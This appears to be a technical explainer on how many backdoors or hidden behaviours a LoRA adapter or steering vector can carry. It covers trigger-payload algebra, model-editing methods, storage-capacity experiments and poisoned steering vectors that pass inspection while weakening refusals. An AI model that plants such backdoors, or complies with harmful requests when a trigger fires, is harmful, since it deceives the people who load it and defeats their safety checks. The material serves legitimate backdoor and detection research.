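# How Many Hidden Behaviors a Low-Rank Adapter or Steering Vector Can Carry

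## Adapters, steering vectors and what counts as a hidden behavior

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), is a small file of trained numbers that changes how a language model behaves. A steering vector is even smaller, a single list of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal state while the model runs. People publish both for others to load into models they already have, and both can carry behavior that the person loading them does not know about. For instance, an adapter advertised as a spam filter might let through any message that contains a certain phrase. How many hidden behaviors fit in one file depends on what the file can change inside the model and on what counts as one behavior.

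### Weight matrices, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and transforms these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of this computation is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns a vector x of length d_in into a vector Wx of length d_out, where each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Training sets the numbers in these matrices, which are called the model's weights or parameters.

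Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts fit together through the residual stream, a running sum, kept for each token, of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Each part reads from the stream through a matrix, computes a result, and adds it back in. A final matrix then turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Steering vectors work because the same is true of a vector that someone adds at a middle layer, so all the later layers can read it.

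Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new version takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and training only a small correction to some of the matrices. In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the adapted layer uses

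W + (a/r)BA

in place of W. Here B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scale. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so the adapter needs 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in the original. At two bytes per number, that is about 262 kilobytes instead of 34 megabytes. The low rank also limits how the adapter can change the layer's output. Multiplying x by A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B uses them to weight 16 fixed output directions, so the correction is always a combination of those directions.

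In practice, an adapter corrects many matrices at once. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, enough by their measurements to hold about 10 megabytes of arbitrary data. Adapter files are still much smaller than the models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two of the attention matrices in each layer.

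Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. After training, the user can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the base weights by computing W + (a/r)BA once and saving the result. Subtracting (a/r)BA recovers the base weights. The weight difference, which some authors call a delta or a task vector, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. It equals (a/r)BA for a LoRA, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it for a fully fine-tuned model.

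### How a steering vector works and where it comes from

Steering leaves the weights alone. If h is the residual stream at some layer, the program running the model replaces it with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. For a model whose stream is 4096 wide, v has 4096 entries, a thirty-second of what the rank-16 adapter above spends on a single matrix.

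The vector v is usually a difference of averages. One collects texts that show some behavior and matching texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, records h at one layer, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. Everything the two texts share cancels out, leaving mostly the behavior in question. A positive α then strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it, though Panickssery and colleagues found that large values in either direction degrade the text. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, made a French-output vector from only 20 pairs of prompts, one with an instruction to write in French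 and the other without. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists variants that use a single pair of prompts, shift individual attention heads instead of the whole stream, or take the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their average.

The alternative is to train the vector. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) freezes every weight, starts v at zero, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model favors a chosen response, such as the word "cat". *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that such an update can move in any direction in the stream, so a trained vector need not correspond to a concept a person would recognize or to a set of example texts a person could read.

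The two formulas are closely related. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row, so the adapter always adds the same direction b, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns image-generating models, describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. This dependence matters for hidden behavior because it lets the adapter itself compute whether to act. A steering vector adds the same thing every time, so any selectivity has to come from how the frozen layers respond to it.

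### A harmless backdoor

Someone could publish an adapter that writes good English summaries of news articles but switches to French when an article contains a particular three-word phrase. This planted behavior is a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger and the switch to French as its payload. To build it, the publisher mixes poisoned examples into the training data, each pairing an article that contains the phrase with a French summary. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the payload appears as intended. If 97 of 100 articles with the phrase yield French summaries, the rate is 97%. That figure means little unless we also know how often articles without the phrase yield French summaries.

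*Gaperon* (2025) describes a backdoor much like this one in a family of French-English models. The developers planted two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches English text to French and the other switches it to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, scattered through trillions of tokens of training text. On 1,000 new documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. Other researchers can study these backdoors, but the developers planted them during the model's original training, when all the weights could change, so we can't infer from this result what an adapter could do.

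Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through that model's 32 layers in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Attention heads in the early layers gather the three words into the last token position. The residual stream then carries the signal to the last layer, where the MLP does most of the conversion into French. In the layers between, simple classifiers that recognize ordinary French at every layer mostly classify the triggered text as English. Someone monitoring the model's internal state for signs of French would therefore have missed the switch, even though it was already set.

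Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers because they measure different things. A 50% rate would be poor for a classifier backdoor but alarming for a steering vector advertised as a formatting aid. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in an adapter that sorts prompts into malicious and benign. The rate in that paper is the share of 60 malicious test prompts that escape the "malicious" label when preceded by the trigger, counting unreadable answers as escapes. Aidakhmetov and colleagues use no trigger phrase. Their attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a steered model complies with, as judged by a vote of three other models.

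Merging is the remaining term. It means combining several fine-tuned models or adapters into one by arithmetic on their weights, most simply by adding scaled weight differences to a shared base: W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂. Someone might merge the summarizing adapter with an adapter for medical vocabulary, at half strength each, without knowing about the French. Whether the trigger still fires afterwards is a matter for experiment. (Practitioners also say "merging" for folding one adapter into its base. That combines nothing and leaves the behavior as it was.)

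### Four things "how many behaviors" can mean

Most people would probably count triggers, but the number of triggers someone planted can differ from the number of phrases that work. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three Latin words, five of the six possible orders still produced French at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so about 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces inside the words mostly broke the trigger. The six orders could be counted as one trigger or as six. Lelle found that planting one phrase can create an open-ended family of working triggers. An adapter trained on a citation of one internet standard fired on citations of any standard in the same series, with a mean success rate of 96%, but only 17% of the time on similar-looking citations from other bodies. With the same phrase and a different base model, the adapter fired on nearly anything that began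 with "per", the citation's opening word.

Counting payloads can give a different total from counting triggers. Ten phrases that all produce French are ten triggers and one payload, while the Gaperon models have two of each. Payloads also differ greatly in how much the update has to add to the model. A bilingual model can already write French, so the update for a French backdoor only has to detect the phrase and shift the output to French. Kulumba and colleagues cite earlier work on the same models which concluded that the mechanism depends on the model's existing competence in the target language.

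Stored content is different because the base model has no way of producing it. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in an adapter's training data as questions about a fictitious user's code, each with a random number as the answer. A random two-digit code carries 6.6 bits of information and a random eight-digit identifier carries 26.4. The update has to store all of those bits, so the bit is the natural unit here. One of their sets had 36 questions, each with its own eight-digit answer, which makes 36 triggers, 36 payloads and about 950 bits of content. Thirty-six phrases that all switch the reply to French are also 36 triggers, but they share one payload and need none of those 950 bits. Both adapters could fairly be described as holding 36 backdoors, but they would need very different amounts of capacity.

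Changes of disposition have no trigger. The model becomes generally more flattering, for example, or less inclined to refuse. Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven such tendencies. Adding their vector for corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer in a 13-billion-parameter model from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on filtered outputs from a teacher whose instructions give it some trait, and measures how far the student's residual stream has drifted, on average, toward the teacher's. Dispositions come in degrees and are hard to count. The sum of a flattery vector and a French vector is also a single vector, and whether it holds one disposition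 or two depends partly on how it is described.

The line between a disposition and a backdoor is not sharp either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues produced vectors that have their labeled effect on ordinary prompts but also weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. Because this side effect appears only on harmful requests, it resembles a backdoor with a very broad trigger. But it seems more useful to call it a disposition, since there is no secret phrase and anyone who tests the model with harmful requests will see it.

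### What a downloader can inspect

Lelle describes what someone can learn about an adapter downloaded from a public hub, where hundreds of thousands are available. They have all the weights of the adapter and the base model, and can check the base model against a published hash. They know the adapter's intended task and can run it on any input. They may also have trained a clean adapter for the same task to compare it with. From the file alone, they can read the adapter's rank, compute the exact weight difference, and measure its size in each layer.

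They do not have the training data, the trigger or the payload. The usual check, accuracy on the advertised task, is close to useless for finding a hidden behavior. In one of Lelle's comparisons, a clean adapter and a poisoned one both scored 95.7% on the ordinary test set, but the poisoned one let through every malicious prompt that carried the trigger. Trying phrases at random is impractical, because ten thousand common words make a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand a second. Loose triggers of the kind described above shorten the search, but only if the tester happens to start with phrases similar to the trigger.

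A steering vector offers less to inspect than an adapter, though it can come with more documentation. Aidakhmetov and colleagues imagine a publisher who supplies the example texts, the vector, a recommended strength, and a certificate that the vector follows from the texts. The downloader recomputes the vector and gets a match, reads the texts and finds that they look natural, and tries the vector on a few everyday prompts, where it works as labeled. A poisoned vector can pass all three checks, and its certificate can be accurate, because the publisher has altered the example texts by swapping roughly one word in twenty, mostly for near-synonyms. Sending the steered model some harmful requests would have exposed the problem, but a person who wanted French output has no particular reason to try that.

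## What the algebra of low-rank updates and added vectors allows

An adapter's rank, which anyone can read from its file, limits how many independent effects the update can have on one matrix's output. It does not limit the number of backdoor triggers, because any number of inputs can share an effect.

### A four-number example

Suppose a layer receives four numbers. The first is always 1. The second is 1 when the text contains the phrase "copper kettle" and 0 otherwise, and the third does the same for "paper lantern". The fourth, s, represents the subject matter and can take any value. An article with neither phrase is therefore (1, 0, 0, s).

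A rank-1 update can serve two triggers and add nothing on ordinary text. Suppose its row A is (0, 1, 1, 0) and its column b points toward French. The correction is b times Ax, where Ax is the sum of the second and third numbers in x (ignoring the fixed scale, which only stretches b). That sum is 0 for an ordinary article on any subject and 1 for an article with either phrase. With a thousand trigger coordinates, A would contain a thousand ones, and the update would still have rank 1.

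Suppose that "copper kettle" should produce French and "paper lantern" should produce German. At rank 1, both corrections are multiples of the same b, so no choice of A and b works unless the German direction is a multiple of the French one. Rank 2 is enough, because one row can pick out the second number, which scales a French column f, and the other can pick out the third number, which scales a German column g.

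| Input | Numbers | Rank-1 correction | Rank-2 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | (1, 0, 0, s) | 0 | 0 |
| With "copper kettle" | (1, 1, 0, s) | b | f |
| With "paper lantern" | (1, 0, 1, s) | b | g |
| With both | (1, 1, 1, s) | 2b | f + g |

Increasing the rank also cannot make a linear correction respond only when two words appear together. Suppose the second and third numbers stood for the separate words "copper" and "kettle", and the payload should appear only when both are present. The input with both words equals the input with "copper", plus the input with "kettle", minus the ordinary one. A linear correction that is zero on those three inputs is therefore zero on the input with both words. To respond to a phrase but not to its parts, the adapter needs an earlier, nonlinear step that combines the words, as the early attention heads do in the Gaperon models.

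### Adding up directions over a whole model

An adapter often modifies seven matrices in every layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. At rank 16 in a model with 28 layers, this gives 16 × 7 × 28 = 3,136 directions. Only 896 of these directions write straight into the residual stream, because only two of the seven matrices do so. The remaining directions change what the attention heads attend to, what they pass on, or which MLP units activate.

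Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how ranks combine when layers follow one another with nothing nonlinear in between. With two layers, the change to the whole computation is

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁) + W₂Δ₁

Each term on the right has at most the rank R of one adapter, so the total change has rank at most 2R, and with L layers at most RL. Zeng and Lee proved that this limit is attainable. If certain matrices are invertible, some choice of adapters makes the product match the best rank-RL approximation to any desired change. (Ranks also add, at most, when someone sums two adapters for the same matrix.)

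Real models have nonlinear steps between layers, which can let one direction produce more than one independent effect. If the row of the earlier rank-1 update is changed to (0, 1, 3, 0), "copper kettle" adds b and "paper lantern" adds 3b. Suppose two units in a later layer take t, the amount of b present, as input. One outputs max(0, t) and the other outputs max(0, t − 2). The first phrase then gives outputs (1, 0) and the second gives (3, 1). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the next matrix can map them to independent effects, one to French and the other to German.

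The figure of 3,136 is therefore a count of directions, not a limit on the number of payloads. Rank is an exact limit on a single matrix's output but only a rough guide to a whole model, and at high enough rank it stops restricting anything. Zeng and Lee proved that, under mild conditions, adapters can turn a transformer into any other transformer of the same size once their rank reaches half the embedding width. For a width of 4096, that is rank 2,048, or 128 times the rank in the example.

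### MLP layers as stores of keys and values

The toy example gave each trigger a coordinate of its own. Research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model by computing a weight update directly, shows how much of that carries over to real activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the last matrix W of an MLP as a store of pairs. The activation k that enters W is the key, and the output Wk is the value. Their method, ROME, makes one chosen key k* produce a chosen value v* by adding a column times a row:

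W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying this by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ tilts the row away from them, so the formula minimizes the total disturbance to other keys. The update has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA. In tests that edited 10,000 facts one at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

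A backdoor must leave the model's behavior on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The trigger's activation can be written as p + e, where p is a linear combination of ordinary activations and e is orthogonal to all of them. If e is nonzero, the rank-one update v eᵀ/|e|² adds v when the trigger is present and adds nothing on ordinary inputs. If e is zero, no update of any rank can do this, because an update that adds nothing to ordinary activations also adds nothing to any linear combination of them.

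Between these two cases, the required update grows as e shrinks. If the trigger moves the second number in the toy example by only 0.1, the row needs an entry of 10 to deliver the full payload, and an ordinary article with a stray 0.02 in that position receives a fifth of it. A trigger that the model represents almost like ordinary text therefore requires a larger update and leaks more of the payload into ordinary inputs. A larger update is also easier to notice, so this affects detection as well as capacity.

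Real activations seldom leave a direction completely unused. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) confined an edit to the directions in which ordinary activations vary least and treated that variation as zero. On one set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2-7b-chat complied 80.4% of the time when the trigger was present and 9.7% when it was absent, up from 6.1% before the edit. On another set, compliance without the trigger fell from 11.2% to 5.0%. Some of this may be measurement noise, but if the variation were exactly zero, the edit would not have changed the model's behavior without the trigger.

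For many pairs at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the single-key formula with a least-squares problem. Their method, MEMIT, looks for the update Δ that best preserves the old pairs while fitting the new ones:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K are the new keys, and each column of R is the change that one of those keys should produce. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still takes MEMIT as the representative method of its kind. MEMIT changed six MLP layers of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to insert 10,000 facts. The model then gave the intended answer for 96.7% of them, up from 26.4%, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. MEMIT scored this high because it solved for all the facts together. When Meng and colleagues instead applied ROME 10,000 times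 in a row, only 21.0% of the answers came out as intended.

MEMIT's updates can have any rank up to the full width of the model, so this result doesn't show that a low-rank adapter can carry 10,000 payloads. In the same formula, if every key should produce the same change v, then each column of R is v, and Δ reduces to v times a single row, however many keys there are. An update that links 10,000 triggers to one payload therefore has rank 1, while one that stores 10,000 different facts has a higher rank.

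### Interference between stored pairs

Least squares keeps the pairs apart as well as it can, but keys that overlap interfere with one another. The simplest store of all shows how much. Take N pairs of random unit vectors in d dimensions, with keys k₁ to k_N and values v₁ to v_N, and add up the products v_i k_iᵀ. Presenting the first key gives

v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + (k₃·k₁)v₃ + … + (k_N·k₁)v_N

The first term is the right answer, with length 1, and the others are noise. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, so each noise term has a squared length of about 1/d. The noise terms point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add, and with N pairs the total noise has a length of about √(N/d). At d = 4096, this is about 0.1 for 41 pairs, 0.5 for 1,024 pairs, and 1 for 4,096 pairs, which is as large as the right answer.

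That is the error if the output has to be right as a vector. A language model's last step tolerates more error, because the right token only has to score highest. The noise spreads over all d dimensions, so it typically contributes only √N/d to any one candidate's score, which is much smaller. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the dimensions grow, a d by d matrix can make each of N random keys give its own paired output the highest score if d² exceeds 2N log N, and cannot if d² is below it. The logarithm appears because the right answer must beat the highest of N competing scores, not just a typical one. For d = 4096, the formula gives roughly 630,000 pairs. The simple sum of products needs d² to be about four times as large for the same N, so it can store only roughly 170,000.

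Lowering the rank reduces capacity less than one might expect. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) extended the result to matrices whose rank is a fixed fraction of d. A matrix with a quarter of full rank keeps about 62% of the capacity on the N log N scale. At width 4096, that is about 400,000 pairs in a matrix of rank 1,024.

This is consistent with the rank argument, because rank limits the number of independent effects, not the number of distinct outputs. The 400,000 outputs are all combinations of 1,024 directions, and each is slightly closer to its own target than to any other. Without noise, even two directions would be enough. If 100 tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, each has an output that scores it highest, but its lead over its neighbors is only 0.2%. The number of distinct answers that fit into a given number of directions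 therefore depends on how small a lead the model can tolerate.

The theorem does not cover the adapters people share, because its proof requires rank to grow with width, and rank 16 is under half a percent of a width of 4096. Real keys are also not random. Related phrases produce related activations, so their keys interfere more than the estimate allows. The general pattern still appears in trained adapters. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that recall at a fixed rank falls as the number of stored items grows, and falls sooner at lower ranks.

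### A ceiling from counting files

A file with P parameters, where b is now the number of bits per parameter, can take at most 2^(Pb) different forms. To be able to hide any one of M different collections of behavior, someone needs a different file for each collection, so M cannot exceed 2^(Pb). This limit holds for any architecture, training method or shape of the activations.

A rank-16 adapter for one 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters. At 16 bits each, they can hold about 2.1 million bits, enough for at most about 79,000 random eight-digit answers. Real adapters store much less, since Tan and colleagues measured only 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

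The ceiling applies to triggers too, even when they share a payload and need only one rank. Picking one phrase out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. An arbitrary list of a thousand takes about 31 bits per phrase if only those phrases should work. A rule such as "any phrase that begins with *per*" takes very few bits, even though it covers an enormous number of phrases.

Different files can encode the same adapter, because mixing the columns of B and undoing the mixture in the rows of A leaves the product BA unchanged. This removes r² degrees of freedom and leaves r(d_in + d_out − r), which is 130,816 instead of 131,072 in the example. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) uses this number as a bound on how many arbitrary labels an adapter can memorize, but advises reading the bound qualitatively for classification. That seems right, because a classifier only has to put each input on the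 correct side of a boundary, not produce an exact value, so counting one degree of freedom per label is a rule of thumb.

### Why an added vector has no condition of its own

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both a LoRA and a steering vector as a shift in a layer's output. The LoRA's shift is BAh, where h is the layer's input, and the steering vector's shift is a constant. In the toy example, a steering vector would add b to the layer's output for every article, because it has no row A to tell triggered articles from ordinary ones.

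The frozen model has to supply any condition, and a single later unit can be enough. Suppose it outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is 0 for ordinary text and 0.8 for text containing a certain phrase. The unit is off in both cases. Now add a vector that raises t by 0.5 everywhere. Ordinary text reaches 0.5 and the unit stays off, while text with the phrase reaches 1.3 and the unit switches on. The vector is the same for both inputs, but the behavior is not. This works only because the model already separated the phrase from ordinary text, so the publisher of a vector has to find a suitable distinction in the model and cannot write a new one. (The program that adds the vector could check for a phrase first, but then the backdoor is in the program.)

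*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough network can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function even when all its weights are frozen at random values and only the constant added to each hidden unit is trained. A very negative constant turns its unit off, and turning off the right units in a large random network can leave almost any smaller network. In an experiment with 32,000 hidden units, seven different sets of constants made the same frozen weights perform seven image-classification tasks, with accuracy close to that of full training on most of them.

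So a constant can select complex conditional behavior. But the proof requires enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues present it as an existence result, not a claim about scaling. Their networks also had a separate constant for every hidden unit. A steering vector enters through the residual stream, which is usually narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so it cannot set each unit's constant independently. Only experiments can show whether real steering vectors act selectively, and some find that they do.

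Steering can come close to fine-tuning when the activation shift is a function of h, which lets it carry conditions just as an adapter can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that small weight updates and small activation shifts change an MLP's output in much the same way, and its trained shifts of this kind came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average.

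Turning an adapter into a true steering vector means losing its ability to shift different inputs differently. The method in *First-Order Steering* (2026) replaces the adapter's input-dependent shifts with their mean over a dataset, the constant closest to them on average. If one text in a hundred contains the trigger, the resulting vector adds a hundredth of the payload to every text. Ordinary steering has the same limitation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable vectors to behaviors for which different examples need shifts in different directions, so no constant fits them all.

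### Whether training finds these solutions

A proof that a suitable adapter exists does not show how to train it. Zeng and Lee exclude optimization from their results, and Giorlandino and colleagues note that gradient-based training is not guaranteed to reach the capacity they derive at limited rank, although it came close in their simulations.

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) studies fine-tuning that moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly with them. It shows that such training has no inferior solutions to get stuck in once r(r + 1)/2, where r is the rank, exceeds the number of examples times the number of outputs. At rank 16, r(r + 1)/2 is 136, so the guarantee covers up to 135 examples for a model with a single output and none for a language model that scores tens of thousands of tokens.

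*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the gap in adapters for image generators. The adapter was meant to produce a car for "car" and something else for "cool car". Ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples succeeded only 5.4% of the time. With an added training objective that pulled the trigger's internal representation toward that of the target, success rose to 99.8%. The second adapter was also nearly twice as large, with 28 million parameters against 15 million, so its size may explain some of the improvement.

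Lyu and colleagues blame low rank, which they compare to a filter that passes smooth changes and blocks sharp ones. The algebra only partly supports this. Even a rank-1 update can separate two inputs sharply if their activations differ in a direction where ordinary inputs have little or no component. The difficulty with "cool car" may be that it differs so little from "car". The update would then have to be large, and training on the clean examples would oppose it. Low rank alone clearly does not prevent ordinary poisoned training from working, since Lelle's text adapter let through every malicious prompt that carried its trigger.

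How much an adapter stores depends on the training signal as well as the data. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter in two ways on examples with planted two-digit secrets. Supervised training, which shows the model the answers, stored 92% of the secret bits. A form of reinforcement learning that only rewards answers the model happens to produce stored none, even though the adapter had room for all of them.

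## Storage experiments: how many bits adapters and single vectors hold

A file of 16-bit numbers has room for 16 bits per parameter, but training fills only part of it. It is hard to measure how much with ordinary text, because a fine-tuned model that gives a training sentence a higher probability than before may have stored the sentence or simply become better at English. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. In GPT-style models trained from scratch, storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues later used the same method on adapters.

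### Random tokens as a test of capacity

Tan and colleagues drew sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704. A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, which is its codelength. The memorized bits are the amount by which the codelength falls below 704:

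m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

If the adapted model needs 200 bits to encode a sequence, it has memorized the other 504. The total is the sum of m(x), the number of bits memorized for each sequence, over the training set. The same calculation gave less than 0.25 bits per sequence on random sequences outside the training set, so the reduction was specific to the training data.

To find the capacity, they trained the same adapter on larger and larger sets of sequences until the number of bits it stored stopped rising. Their main base model had 2.2 million parameters and was pretrained on Wikipedia text. A rank-16 adapter on it, with 197,000 parameters, stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences and 653,000 from 8,192, although the second set carried four times as much information. Training lasted up to 256,000 steps.

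| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
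| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Prompt tuning, 190 input vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The full fine-tuning figure of 3.95 is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found for models trained from scratch at the same numerical precision. The rank-16 adapter reaches 86% of the full fine-tuning figure, so a large adapter uses its parameters almost as efficiently.

### What changes the figure

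Storage grows slightly faster than rank. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 multiplies the number of parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23.

An adapter's capacity also depends on which matrices it modifies. Of the three adapters in the table with nearly the same number of parameters, the one on MLP matrices stores about 50% more than the one on attention matrices. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP update changes the residual stream directly at the position where the model predicts, while an attention update works through averages over earlier positions. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 2.27 bits for MLP and 0.53 for attention, but the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow it.

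Measured storage was 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. The last doubling of training time added only 2 to 7%, so the final figures are probably close to the limit for this kind of training. They also come from far more repetition than ordinary fine-tuning, which makes only a few passes over its data. The rank-16 adapter went through its 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times.

Pretraining the base model turned out not to matter for how much random data an adapter could store. The rank-16 adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a randomly initialized model, against 2.80 on the pretrained one, because the random model's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits, slightly more than the 2.96 they got by adding the same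 number to the pretrained model. Pretraining may even reduce storage slightly, because the pretrained model starts with confident wrong predictions about random tokens. It needed 1,165 bits to encode an average sequence before training, and an adapter has to bring that down to 704 before any storage registers.

The figure for larger models is less certain. Rank-1 adapters reached 2.53 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and both were still rising. They reached only 0.73 to 1.32 on three models from the older Pythia family. Estimates for full models also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts, alongside the 3.6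 from random tokens. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable working figure for an adapter, though capacity varies between models.

### From bits to trigger-response pairs

Tan and colleagues use this figure to estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 10 megabytes (40 million parameters at 2 bits each). That is an eighth of the adapter's file size, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The estimate extrapolates from rank-1 adapters on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. It may well be low, because those measurements were still rising and per-parameter storage increased with rank on the small model.

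Dividing 80 million by the number of bits in each pair gives a ceiling on the number of pairs at this rate of storage.

| What each pair has to store | Bits | Most pairs in 80 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| A random two-digit response | 6.6 | 12 million |
| A random eight-digit response | 26.4 | 3 million |
| A random 64-token response | 704 | 114,000 |
| An arbitrary trigger for a shared payload | 20 | 4 million |
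| An arbitrary trigger and its own eight-digit response | 46.4 | 1.7 million |

The first three rows count only the bits for the response, which is enough if the model's behavior on other questions does not matter. A backdoor also has to stay inactive on other inputs. If it may misfire on one phrase in a million, a random detector with that firing rate has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on the intended trigger, so specifying one that does takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Only arbitrary triggers need these extra bits, not a family of triggers that follows a simple rule.

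The planting experiments discussed later fall far short of these totals, partly for reasons that have little to do with the adapter's capacity.

### Why trained adapters fall short

The planted secrets show how much storage depends on repetition. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, mainly to read a field, such as an ID number, from a personnel record in the prompt. They scattered the secret questions and answers among the ordinary examples. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the training set. It stored 18.9 bits when a secret appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. The adapter missed 40% of the 36 secrets, although together they came to only about 950 bits and it had room for 4.4 million at 2 bits per parameter.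 Giving each of 3 million pairs the sixteen appearances and three passes that worked best here would take about 145 million training examples.

A model can store most of a number's bits and still get the number wrong. If it stores 23.8 of 26.4 bits and samples its output, the missing 2.6 bits leave it a probability of 2^(−2.6), or about one in six, of producing the exact number. At 18.9 bits, the chance is about one in 180. Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, can succeed more often, depending on where the missing bits fall. If the 2.6 bits are spread evenly over eight one-digit tokens, each correct digit has a probability of about 80%, so the model outputs the whole number correctly. If they all fall on one digit, the correct digit has a probability of only 16%, and the model may output a different one.

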